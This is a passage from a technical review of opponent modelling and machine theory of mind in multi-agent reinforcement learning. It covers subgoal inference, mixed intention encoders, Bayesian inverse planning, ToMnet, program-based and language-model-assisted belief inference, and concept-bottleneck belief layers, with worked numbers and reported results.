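Yu, Jiang and Lu argued in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (2024) that predicting an opponent's next action is short-sighted. For example, an opponent that has to move two squares up and two to the right can take six shortest routes, all ending on the same square. Their method, OMG, instead predicts an embedding of a state a few steps ahead, which they call a subgoal.

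To make the training targets, the program goes back over finished episodes. At each moment it looks at the next H states and picks one using the modelling agent's own value function, V(s, g), which estimates the reward to come from state s if the subgoal is g. The optimistic version, meant for cooperative games, picks the state with the highest value. The conservative version, for games with conflicting interests, picks the lowest. A pretrained network p turns the chosen state s_g into a distribution over embeddings. A second network q, which sees the history τ of states and of both agents' actions, learns to infer the embedding by maximising

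E_q[ log p(sₜ | g, τₜ) ] − KL( q(g | τₜ, sₜ) ‖ p(g | s_g) ).

The first term rewards embeddings from which a decoder can reconstruct the current state. The second penalizes distance from the embedding of the chosen future state. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q(s, g, a), the estimated return of action a given the state s and the inferred subgoal g.

OMG picks the opponent's "subgoal" from the states that soon followed, choosing the one with the highest or lowest expected return for the modelling agent. The term "subgoal" is therefore too strong, because the opponent may never have been trying to reach that state.

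On StarCraft maps with unfamiliar partners, the optimistic version of OMG beat LIAM, an action predictor and a learner with no model, although the conservative version only matched the learner with no model. With a horizon of H = 1, the method is close to action prediction, and with H = 10 it did worse because it could skip important states. When Yu and colleagues decoded the inferred subgoals in a foraging game, the opponent later passed through the predicted state less than 20% of the time. They explain that predictions several steps ahead are hard to verify, partly because the modelling agent's own behaviour can change where the opponent goes. A higher score therefore does not prove that the embedding forecasts the opponent's plans, and displaying the embedding to users as a forecast would be a mistake.

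### Mixing four targets

Each of these methods uses one kind of target, chosen before training starts. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) tests whether any one choice works everywhere and proposes MIX, which learns how to combine several. MIX has four recurrent encoders that each receive the modelling agent's observation and previous action. One learns to predict the other agents' actions, one their current observations, one the joint state a step or two ahead, and one the modelling agent's own reward over the next few steps. The encoders have separate losses and share no weights.

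MIX first projects the four embeddings zᵏ to vectors eᵏ of equal length. A gating layer g then assigns the weights:

eᵏ = LayerNorm(pᵏ(zᵏ))

[w¹, …, w⁴] = softmax( g([e¹, …, e⁴]) )

z_MIX = Σₖ wᵏ ⊙ eᵏ

LayerNorm rescales each vector, and the softmax makes the four weights sum to 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the result has its own set of weights. Suppose the four encoders supply 0.5, −1, 2 and 0 for one entry, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The policy then receives 0.05 − 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.45 for that entry. The policy's gradients stop before the encoders, so the encoders learn only from prediction. Those gradients do train the projections and the gate, so reward determines how much of each encoder's output reaches the policy.

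The reward encoder has an unusual loss. For each moment t in a batch B, the program computes the modelling agent's total reward R over the next few steps, and the encoder has to pick out the right total from all those in the batch:

L = −E[ log ( exp(h(zₜ) · l(Rₜ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(h(zₜ) · l(Rⱼ)/τ) ) ], with j running over B.

Here h and l are small networks that turn the embedding and the reward into comparable vectors, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar candidates. Minimising such a contrastive loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the embedding and future reward. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues prove that increasing this information lowers an upper bound on the agent's uncertainty about its return. The proof doesn't require the information to be about the other agent, and an encoder could also lower the loss by representing whether food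 is nearby. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to identify the opponent from the reward embedding. Its accuracy was well above chance and higher than with embeddings from an untrained encoder.

They tested MIX in four environments:

- **Kuhn poker**, a two-player game with three cards, against opponents that follow coded strategies.
- **Predator-prey**, where the modelling agent is the prey and can see the three predators only at close range. It gains reward for touching exactly one predator and loses reward for touching several.
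- **Level-based foraging**, where two agents compete for food but have to cooperate to pick up the larger items. Both see everything.
- **Google Research Football**, where the agent has to score against six built-in opponents in full view.

For predator-prey and foraging, the researchers trained sets of opponents with no added diversity, a little or a lot. In every game except football, they tested each method against the opponents from training ("seen") and against new ones ("unseen"). MIX and LIAM did best in poker against both kinds of opponent. Against seen opponents, MIX was broadly ahead in predator-prey. In foraging, only OMG equalled it, and only in the two less diverse settings. Against unseen opponents, every method scored lower and the results were noisier, but the pattern was similar, except that OMG was slightly ahead in foraging with no added diversity. MIX was clearly ahead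 in football.

In predator-prey, against seen opponents with no added diversity, OMG scored lower than a memoryless policy with no opponent model. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to OMG's reliance on reconstructing the future global state, which is difficult when the agent can't see most of the state. With the same prediction target, OMG had beaten a policy with no opponent model in Yu and colleagues' own predator-prey experiment, but there it could use the full history of states and the modelling agent was one of the predators.

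Policies that received only one of the four embeddings showed the same dependence on the task.

| Environment | Strong single target | MIX compared with the single targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Other agent's observation | Slightly behind the observation target, ahead of the rest |
| Predator-prey | Own future reward | Level with the best |
| Foraging | Own future reward | Ahead of all |
| Football | Other agents' actions | Ahead of all |

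Each target, used alone, did poorly in at least one environment. Future reward, for instance, was the best single target in two environments but did poorly in poker, where the hidden card matters most.

The researchers also estimated how much each encoder influenced the combined embedding, by multiplying each input by the output's sensitivity to it. The shares were generally between 10% and 45%, so every encoder contributed and none dominated everywhere. This measure describes sensitivity to small changes, so a share of 40% doesn't mean that the agent would lose 40% of its score without that encoder.

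The mixing itself seems to improve performance. In one foraging setting, MIX beat a version that joined the four embeddings end to end, one that trained a single encoder on all four targets, and one that selected only one embedding at each step. It also beat LIAM and OMG when all three had the same number of parameters. The extra computing time is moderate. MIX took 5.18 milliseconds to choose an action and 4.32 hours to train, compared with 1.83 milliseconds and 3.18 hours for the policy with no model.

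These experiments are less informative about the emergent route than LIAM's, because the policy with no opponent model had no memory in which one could form. A recurrent policy trained on reward alone might have closed some of the gap.

### What this means for labelled intentions

No single definition of intention worked for every task, and the mixture that performed best has no defined meaning. This is awkward for a designer who wants to label a variable "intention". If one entry in the policy's input is 0.45, nobody can tell what it measures or whether it is high or low. The gate's weights are easy to inspect, but a large weight on the observation encoder doesn't show what the partner saw.

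If the policy chose actions using a label like "heading for onions: 0.8", an engineer could read, check and correct the value, and refer to it in a proof. With MIX, an engineer could read only some of this information, by keeping the decoders that the method normally discards after training. The decoders would give a predicted action or observation for each moment. But those predictions come from before the mixing, so they don't show how the policy used the information, and editing them would have no effect.

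MIX's results don't show that labelled goals are worse targets, because none of its four targets was a labelled goal. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues left goal lists out because many environments don't supply one. Where the goals are known, a readable model can do well. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied two agents with limited vision competing for food on a grid. They argue against predicting whole future states because most of a state, such as the position of the walls, carries no information about the opponent's goal. Their model instead outputs a heatmap, readable at a glance, of the probability that each square is the opponent's next destination. The policy receives this heatmap as an extra layer of the map.

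On a map with scattered food and a short range of vision, an even split would give each agent 3.5 items. Against the opponent from training, the agent with the heatmap averaged 3.33 and one without it about 2.7. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heatmap after training, the average of the agent with the heatmap fell to 2.23, so its policy did depend on the heatmap, though part of the drop may have come from giving the network an input unlike any in its training. Under a less stable training method, agents with the heatmap kept some or all of their advantage even after blanking, which suggests that the opponent model had mainly helped the policy to learn in that case.

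The benefit nearly vanished on a map with plentiful food wherever the ordinary agent trained well. With the more stable training method, it was also close to zero against an opponent that saw the whole map and tried to be first to the food nearest the modelling agent. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's intent is about the modelling agent itself, so predicting it adds little to what the agent already knows. The experiments used only three training runs per setting. The agent without the heatmap also lacked the observation history used to compute it, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than from predicting goals.

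Petran and Edelkamp's labelling method is also less suited to modelling beliefs because it records what the opponent achieved, which may differ from what it intended. After each episode, the program labels every step with the square where the opponent next collected food. Suppose someone labelled the kitchen this way. The partner sets off for the onions because it thinks the pot is empty, sees on the way that the pot is full, and fetches a plate instead. Every step of its walk would be labelled "plate", including those towards the onions, and the training data would lose the evidence of its false belief.

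## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

When the partner heads for the onions, sees that the pot is full and turns back for a plate, its path is evidence of both its beliefs and its goals. A modelling agent needs some account of how goals and beliefs lead to actions to use that evidence. An engineer can write this account by hand, train a network to learn it from the behaviour of many agents, or have a language model supply it.

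### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat the interpretation of behaviour as planning in reverse. Their method, Bayesian inverse planning, starts with an ordinary planner. For each goal g that the partner might have, the planner computes Q_g(s, a), the return the partner could expect from action a in state s if g were its goal. A perfectly rational partner would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents take detours and make mistakes, so the method assumes a noisily rational partner, which takes better actions more often:

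P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b)), with b running over the available actions.

If β = 0, the partner acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. Bayes' rule then turns the observed actions into a probability for each goal:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g).

Suppose that the partner in the kitchen wants either onions or plates, each with prior probability 0.5, and takes a step towards the onions. It would take that step with probability 0.8 if it wanted onions and 0.3 if it wanted plates. The probability that it wants onions is now

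(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73.

After a second such step, it is (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.88. The modelling agent can also predict the partner's next step by averaging over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. After the first step, the probability that the next one is also towards the onions is about 0.66.

These numbers depend on assumptions as well as on the partner's behaviour. If the partner has only two moves to choose from, doubling β changes the probabilities of the observed step under the two goals from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.94 and 0.16, and the posterior after that same step rises from 0.73 to 0.86. The posterior also depends on the prior over goals, including whether the goal can change. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through mazes with three possible destinations, and asked at various points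 where it was heading. The model that best matched people's answers allowed the agent to change its goal on the way. In the kitchen, if there were a 25% chance after each step that the partner picked a new goal at random, two steps towards the onions would give a posterior of 0.84 instead of 0.88.

An engineer can inspect every quantity in this calculation, such as the list of goals, the prior, and how strongly each step counted for each goal. But the engineer also has to supply nearly all of it by hand, including β, a model of the environment, and a planner that can solve the environment for every goal. Self Other-Modeling avoids the separate planner by reusing the modelling agent's own policy network.

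### Wanting plates, or believing the onions are gone

The 2009 model assumes that the observed agent sees everything, so its beliefs always match the facts. Without that assumption, the same action can have very different explanations. For example, a cook that walks past the pile of onions without taking one may want a plate, or it may want an onion but believe that the pile is empty. The table starts from equal prior probabilities for the four combinations of goal and belief.

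| The cook wants | It believes the pile is | Probability of walking past | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| An onion | Full | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| An onion | Empty | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A plate | Full | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A plate | Empty | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The walk nearly rules out one combination and leaves the other three equally likely. Watching the cook repeat it ten more times would not separate them, because all three predict the walk equally well. Knowing what the cook has seen helps. If the cook looked at the full pile a moment ago, the modelling agent might set the prior probability of "empty" at 0.05, and after seeing the same walk it would assign a probability of 0.86 to the cook wanting a plate.

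Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built this kind of evidence into inverse planning. They assume an agent that sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans from those beliefs. For a single action a, the observer computes

P(b₀, b₁, d, p, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | p, b₀) × P(p | s) × P(b₀, d, s),

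where s is the situation, p is what the agent perceives in it, b₀ and b₁ are its beliefs before and after perceiving, and d is its desires. From right to left, the factors are the prior, what the agent would see, how its beliefs would change, and how it would then act.

In the experiments, a hungry student looks for lunch in an area with up to two food trucks. In one animation, he can see a Korean truck from his office. He walks past it to check a parking spot behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The model infers that he most wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck is present, and that he had probably expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. Passing the Korean truck suggests that he hoped for something better, and turning back shows that he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food. Sixteen people who watched the animation gave the same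 answer.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with simpler ones across 73 scenarios of this kind. In a second experiment, people had to infer the locations of three food carts they could not see from how the agent searched. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
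| Assumes that the agent's beliefs are true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes that walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes true beliefs fails completely on beliefs, as expected, but it also does worse on desires, because it treats a walk made in error as evidence of a preference. The last row shows that a high score in the second column doesn't require a model of minds. A weighted sum of motion cues matched the belief judgements about as well as the full model did, although its weights had to be fitted separately to each experiment. The scores are also correlations with human observers' judgements, and they can't measure accuracy because the agent was a triangle on a screen and had no actual beliefs.

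Planning under partial observability is intractable in general, and Baker and colleagues relied on approximate planners that work well on small grids. The agent they observe also ignores its observer. If the observed agent reasons about the observer too, the inference becomes nested and requires much more computation.

### When more observation cannot help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem arises more generally. They write an agent's policy as π = p(R), where R is its reward function and the planner p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including the agent's biases and errors. A false belief about the onions would be part of p. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner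 that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

A cook who always fetches onions may value onions and plan well, may hate onions and reliably choose the worst action by its own standards, or may value nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every state, so even an observer who knows the complete policy can't tell which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program can be used to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. The "fixed routine" explanation adds almost no length to the program for π, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, so the explanation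 in which the cook hates onions is about as simple as the one in which the cook values them. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a real human's values and biases would be longer than these degenerate ones. The result assumes a programming language in which these operations are short to write, which seems a mild condition.

A modelling agent that only has to predict its partner in familiar situations doesn't need to choose between the competing explanations, since they predict the same behaviour there. The choice matters when the agent wants to help its partner get what it values, or when the situation changes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, gives the example of someone who seems to prefer staying at home but may be looking after a child. In that case, a model that had learned a preference for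 staying at home would make the wrong prediction once childcare became available. Behaviour also only partly determines an agent's internal model of the world, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible in a new situation given that uncertainty.

One reply is to assume more structure. Noisy rationality already does this by excluding the cook who reliably acts against its own interests. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a stronger condition from van der Laan and colleagues, under which the reward can be identified exactly if the observer knows of a policy that earns zero expected reward in every state. In the kitchen, it would be enough to know that standing still always earns the partner zero reward. But such assumptions may be false, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that the inferred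 reward can be badly wrong when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

Another approach is to vary the situation. If somebody moves the onions into plain view and the cook still walks past, it probably doesn't want one. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies this idea to agents that care to some degree about one another's rewards. Even when the observer knows how altruistic each agent is, their rewards remain ambiguous unless the observer sees them interact in several different groups. Varying the situation works well for agents that plan optimally, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity for an observer who knows nothing about how the agent plans. A cook that hates onions and plans to minimise its own reward would behave in every kitchen like one that likes onions and plans well.

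The most practical response for multi-agent reinforcement learning is to use labels. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. Such labels are easy to produce for scripted partners in a simulator, and they provide information about reward that observation alone can't. However, they provide it only for partners like those in the training data, and a human cook who joins later may connect goals to actions differently.

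### Learning to infer: ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, replaced the hand-written planner with a network, ToMnet, that watches many agents and learns to predict new ones. It has three parts:

- The **character net** reads each of the agent's past episodes separately and adds up the results to form an embedding, e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ), where τⱼ is the record of episode j. This describes what is stable about the agent, such as its favourite object.
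- The **mental-state net** reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with e_char, and produces a second embedding, e_mental.
- The **prediction net** takes both embeddings and the current state. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, for which objects it will consume, and for where it will spend its time.

All three parts are trained together to reduce prediction error, without being told what the agents want or how they plan. Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that moved at random with fixed probabilities, for which the ideal Bayesian predictions are easy to calculate, and ToMnet's predictions came close to these. In effect, the network learned to do the inference that inverse planning makes explicit.

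The false-belief experiment used agents trained by reinforcement learning in a grid with four objects. Each agent preferred one object but had to visit another location, the subgoal, first. It could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. When it reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, it saw the swap and became much less likely to go back to where its favourite object had been. If the swap happened further away, the agent went back as before, acting on a false belief.

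ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including every swap. It trained on 40 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 40 new ones, using four past episodes of each. It correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's next move and that distant ones mostly would not. However, it also predicted some effect from swaps that the agents could not have seen, so the boundary between the two was less sharp than in the agents' actual behaviour. The pattern was much the same when the training data contained no swaps.

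This is a false-belief test with a proper control, since visible and invisible swaps call for different predictions. But the test measures what the agent does straight after the swap, so a rule like "for distant objects, use the positions from a moment ago" would produce the same predictions. Such a rule partly tracks the agent's belief, but the result can't show that the network stores a representation of that belief.

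Rabinowitz and colleagues then made the beliefs explicit by training the observed agents to report where they thought each object was, and training ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour alone. Agents with a narrower view reported more false beliefs, and ToMnet predicted this. The reports were a separate output that did not affect the agents' actions, so ToMnet learned to predict what an agent would report, which may not be what drove its behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not expect the method to scale in this form, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training and no network can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. A later model, trained on simulated pedestrians, passes its predictions through a bottleneck of labelled beliefs and desires.

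A person can read ToMnet's predictions and, in the extended version, its map of where the agent believes each object to be. The embeddings are harder to read, because the researchers had to plot them against known facts about the agents to discover what they meant. With eight unconstrained numbers per agent, they found no structure. After they added a penalty on how much information the character embedding could carry, two of the numbers indicated the type of agent and two its favourite object. The embedding also separated agents without memory into two groups that nobody had noticed, one following walls on the right and the other on the left.

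ToMnet's designer has to provide a large population of agents to watch and an observer that sees the entire state, but not a hand-written planner or list of goals. A cook in a partially observed kitchen can't see the entire state. ToMnet also only observes and predicts, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left for future work the step of building it into an agent that acts.

### Models of others written as programs

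A more recent approach models the other agent as a short computer program. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses programs in this way, whereas the programs that language models wrote for OvercookedV2 were policies for playing the game. The paper starts from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, which an observer can predict without inferring what anyone believes.

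Their system, ROTE, shows a language model what an agent has seen and done and asks for Python programs that would produce the same behaviour. It collects 30 candidates and weights them by Bayes' rule:

P(λ | history) ∝ P(λ) × Πₜ P(aₜ | oₜ, λ).

Here λ is a program, and its prior P(λ) is the probability the language model assigned to its text. A program outputs one action at each step, so ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, for instance, each correct prediction would multiply a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.02. ROTE replaces programs that fit badly, then runs the rest and takes a weighted vote on the next action.

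Jha and colleagues tested it in two environments. The first was a grid where agents move coloured blocks, tested with ten scripted agents and with people acting out the same ten scripts. The second was a household simulator where language-model agents do chores. The methods compared included prompting a language model directly for the next action, and AutoToM, in which a language model proposes beliefs and goals for inverse planning. The table gives each method's accuracy with its best language model.

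| Agents to predict | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Random guessing among the grid's six actions would score about 17%, so neither alternative predicted people better than chance. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which looks more like a failure to produce usable output than poor inference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about inverse planning in general.

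ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as 25 human predictors, although the humans had first watched three extra examples of each agent. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, but the humans were clearly better when the agent was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Once ROTE has its programs, it can run them in a new layout without querying the language model again, and it was more accurate than the alternatives there too.

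An engineer can read these programs, edit them and run them on situations that haven't happened yet. One sample program has three internal states, "idle", "move" and "interact". If the agent is standing on a block with nothing in its hands, the program picks up the block. Otherwise, it chooses a random direction that isn't blocked. A reader can see from the code that this program attributes no goal to the agent.

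Readable text can still be wrong. ROTE sometimes has the language model summarise the behaviour in words before it writes any code, and one summary described an agent on a regular patrol as exploring at random. The designer also still has to specify how to turn observations into text, which actions are available, a template for the programs, and how strictly the programs must follow that template.

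ROTE's main limitation for the kitchen is that it predicts only actions. A program might contain the line "if the pot looked empty when last seen, fetch an onion", which would amount to a belief, but the method neither requires such a line nor checks it against what the partner saw. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit partially observable tasks better.

### Language models that propose and Bayes' rule that scores

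Inverse planning represents beliefs and goals explicitly, but someone must list the possibilities in advance. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) introduces LAIP, a system that instead prompts a language model for a set of hypotheses about what an agent prefers. At each step, the model estimates how likely the agent would be to choose each available action under each hypothesis. After the agent acts, LAIP uses ordinary arithmetic to update the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

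LAIP was tested on a restaurant task adapted from the food-truck task in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). An agent walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, passes a Mexican one, reaches a room from which it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that it prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Using GPT-4o (2024) and 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when told to follow LAIP's steps within a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for the ranking correctly fell to 0.3%.

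Across ten walks, LAIP's probabilities with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. Doing the final arithmetic outside the language model made no difference for GPT-4o but helped several smaller models considerably.

A person can inspect LAIP's hypotheses, which are plain sentences, as well as the estimated probability of each action under each hypothesis and the running totals. If LAIP reaches a strange conclusion, an engineer can find the estimate that caused it. However, these estimates come only from the language model, not from a planner.

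The prompt in the restaurant task also gives LAIP much of what it would otherwise have to infer. It lists every room, every permitted move and which restaurants are visible from where, and states that restaurants are nearly always open. At each step it adds what the agent can currently see. This information separates belief from desire, so LAIP's hypotheses are mostly about preferences. An engineer who used LAIP in the kitchen would have to keep telling it what the partner had seen, which a cook with a limited view has trouble knowing.

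Results on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment, suggest that false beliefs remain difficult. Each question asks what the person is looking for. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly, including BIP-ALM, an earlier system that combines inverse planning with a specially trained language model.

| | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | Future actions | All |
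|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| BIP-ALM | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

LAIP has the best overall score of the three systems, but nearly all of its lead comes from questions in which the person's belief changes during the search. When the person's belief is false, LAIP does barely better than GPT-4 alone and much worse than BIP-ALM. For choosing a system to work with the partner who wrongly thinks the pot is empty, the false-belief score is a better guide than the overall score.

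## Building labelled beliefs into a policy

A system like LAIP can infer what a partner probably wants, but a cooking agent may not act on that inference. To ensure that it can affect the agent's actions, an engineer can make the labelled variables a bottleneck inside the policy. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys such networks, called concept bottleneck models. In the kitchen, the first stage might estimate whether the pot is full and whether the partner thinks it is, and the second stage would use those estimates to choose an action.

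Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) proposed an interpretable model of mental states for systems that interact with people in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*. The 2023 method of Oguntola and colleagues builds beliefs into the policies of reinforcement learning agents.

### The belief layer, the residual and the penalty

The designer first lists the facts that matter in the task. For each fact, a layer in the policy network outputs an estimate b. During training, a loss L_belief compares b with the true value from the simulator. The loss is cross-entropy for a fact with a few possible values, such as whether a door is locked, and squared error for a continuous quantity. This gives every number in the layer a stated meaning.

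The list will rarely cover everything the policy needs. For example, a cook that knows only what is in the pot and what its partner believes about the pot's contents can't find its way around the counters. A second network therefore compresses the observation x into a residual, z = r(x), and the rest of the policy chooses an action from b and z.

But the residual also gives the policy a way round the labels. If z happens to encode whether the pot is full, the policy may read it there and ignore b, and an engineer would then see an accurate belief that has no effect on behaviour. Oguntola and colleagues discourage this by penalising the mutual information between b and z, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Mutual information is hard to compute for long vectors, so they minimise an estimated upper bound. A separate network q learns to predict the residual from the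 beliefs, and the penalty is

L_residual = E_matched[ log q(z | b) ] − E_shuffled[ log q(z | b) ].

Matched pairs take b and z from the same moment, and shuffled pairs take them from different moments. Suppose the pot is full half of the time and z is a single bit that agrees with the belief 90% of the time. With an accurate q and base-2 logarithms, the average log-probability under q is −0.47 for matched pairs and −1.74 for shuffled pairs. The penalty is the difference, 1.27 bits. The mutual information is only 0.53 bits, so the bound is loose, but both quantities fall to zero when z is independent of the belief.

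The policy network minimises a weighted sum,

L_policy = α L_PPO + β L_belief + γ L_residual,

where L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If reward could also adjust the belief layer, the labels might lose their meaning. For example, overlooking a finished soup may cost more than making a wasted trip, so training could push "pot full" upwards until a value of 0.9 meant "fetch a plate anyway". Oguntola and colleagues therefore block the gradients from the policy and the reward before they reach the belief network, which learns only from the true values. With the block in place, β mainly sets how fast the beliefs improve. The choice of γ is harder, because the residual has to be useful to the policy and also independent of the beliefs. Where the partner is standing, for instance, is often evidence of what it has seen, so a strictly independent residual would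 lose some information about its position.

Even with all these parts, the policy is free to give the beliefs no weight if they don't help it earn reward.

### Rewarding agents for predicting one another's beliefs

So far, each belief is about the world. The next step in the method is to second-order beliefs. Suppose that a door is locked but agent A believes it is unlocked. Agent B should believe that the door is locked and that A thinks it is unlocked. (The paper's printed example swaps B's two beliefs.) Each agent estimates what agent i believes as

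Bᵢ = b + f(x)ᵢ,

its own belief plus a learned correction. If the correction is zero, the agent assumes that everyone shares its beliefs, like the program that had "knows" but lacked "thinks".

During training, the program compares each estimate with the actual output of the other agent's belief layer, b⁽ⁱ⁾, and subtracts the average error over the K agents from the reward:

r = r_task − λ (1/K) Σᵢ loss(Bᵢ, b⁽ⁱ⁾).

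Oguntola and colleagues chose a reward over an auxiliary loss because a reward also affects which situations the agent seeks out. The agent can earn more reward by moving to where it can see what the others are looking at, or by communicating so that their beliefs become easier to predict. Another reason for the gradient block is that, without it, an opponent could learn to output false beliefs to spoil the predictions.

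When the loss is cross-entropy, the reward also favours situations in which the other agents are certain, whether or not they are right. If another agent assigns 0.5 to each of two possibilities, even a perfect prediction of its belief has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a perfect prediction of a certain belief has a loss of zero. With a partner, favouring certainty encourages sharing information, but with an opponent it could equally encourage deception.

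Oguntola and colleagues tested the method on a deception task. One of two landmarks is the target, and a team of "good" agents earns more when a member is close to the target and the single adversary is far from it. The good agents receive a weighted sum of their distances to the target, from which they can work out where it is. The adversary must guess the target by watching them, and the episode ends when the adversary reaches either landmark. The labelled facts are which landmark is the target and how much each good agent's distance counts towards the team's reward. The table gives average rewards over five random seeds.

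| Beliefs | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order, all agents | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| First-order, plus second-order reward for the good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| First-order, plus second-order reward for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the second-order reward did better, and the other side did worse. The first-order layer alone hardly changed what the agents did. The good agents still drifted towards separate landmarks, and the adversary still seemed to wander at random. Good agents with the second-order reward sometimes swapped landmarks, and an adversary with it moved more decisively.

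Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they come from one simple environment. The paper reports rewards but not how accurate the beliefs were, so the good agents may have gained either from knowing what the adversary believed or just from being pushed to behave differently. It also doesn't compare versions with and without the mutual-information penalty. The method needs a simulator for its labels, but only during training, so in principle a trained agent could work with people.

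A reward can also target other agents' beliefs without a belief layer in the policy. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained soldiers in a game where four blue players try to rescue a general, a lone red player tries to find and kill him, and a green player harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to. A separate module estimates how each of red's actions would look to the others and calculates

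ρ = P(action | red's true role) / P(action), with the second probability averaged over the roles that the observer thinks possible.

Red's bonus is −log ρ. If a red player would take an action with probability 0.6 and the observer would expect it with probability 0.3 overall, ρ is 0.6/0.3 = 2, and red loses 0.69 because the action suggests that it is red. If those probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3, red would gain 1.10.

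The bonus made Blue players' beliefs less accurate, as intended. The average probability they assigned to the other players' true roles fell from 0.707 to 0.617, below the 0.659 they could have reached just by knowing the team sizes. The bonus had a much smaller effect on Red's score, which rose from −8.71 to −7.21 in a game where a win is worth 10 and a loss −10. The module is discarded after training, so an engineer would have no beliefs to read in the finished agent.

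### Correcting labels while the agent runs

If a policy acts through its labels, someone should be able to fix its behaviour by correcting a wrong label. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a game of tag. Defenders learn to keep attackers away from a goal, and each robot can remove a nearby opponent by facing and tagging it. The attackers follow scripts that send them along the left side, the right side or in random directions.

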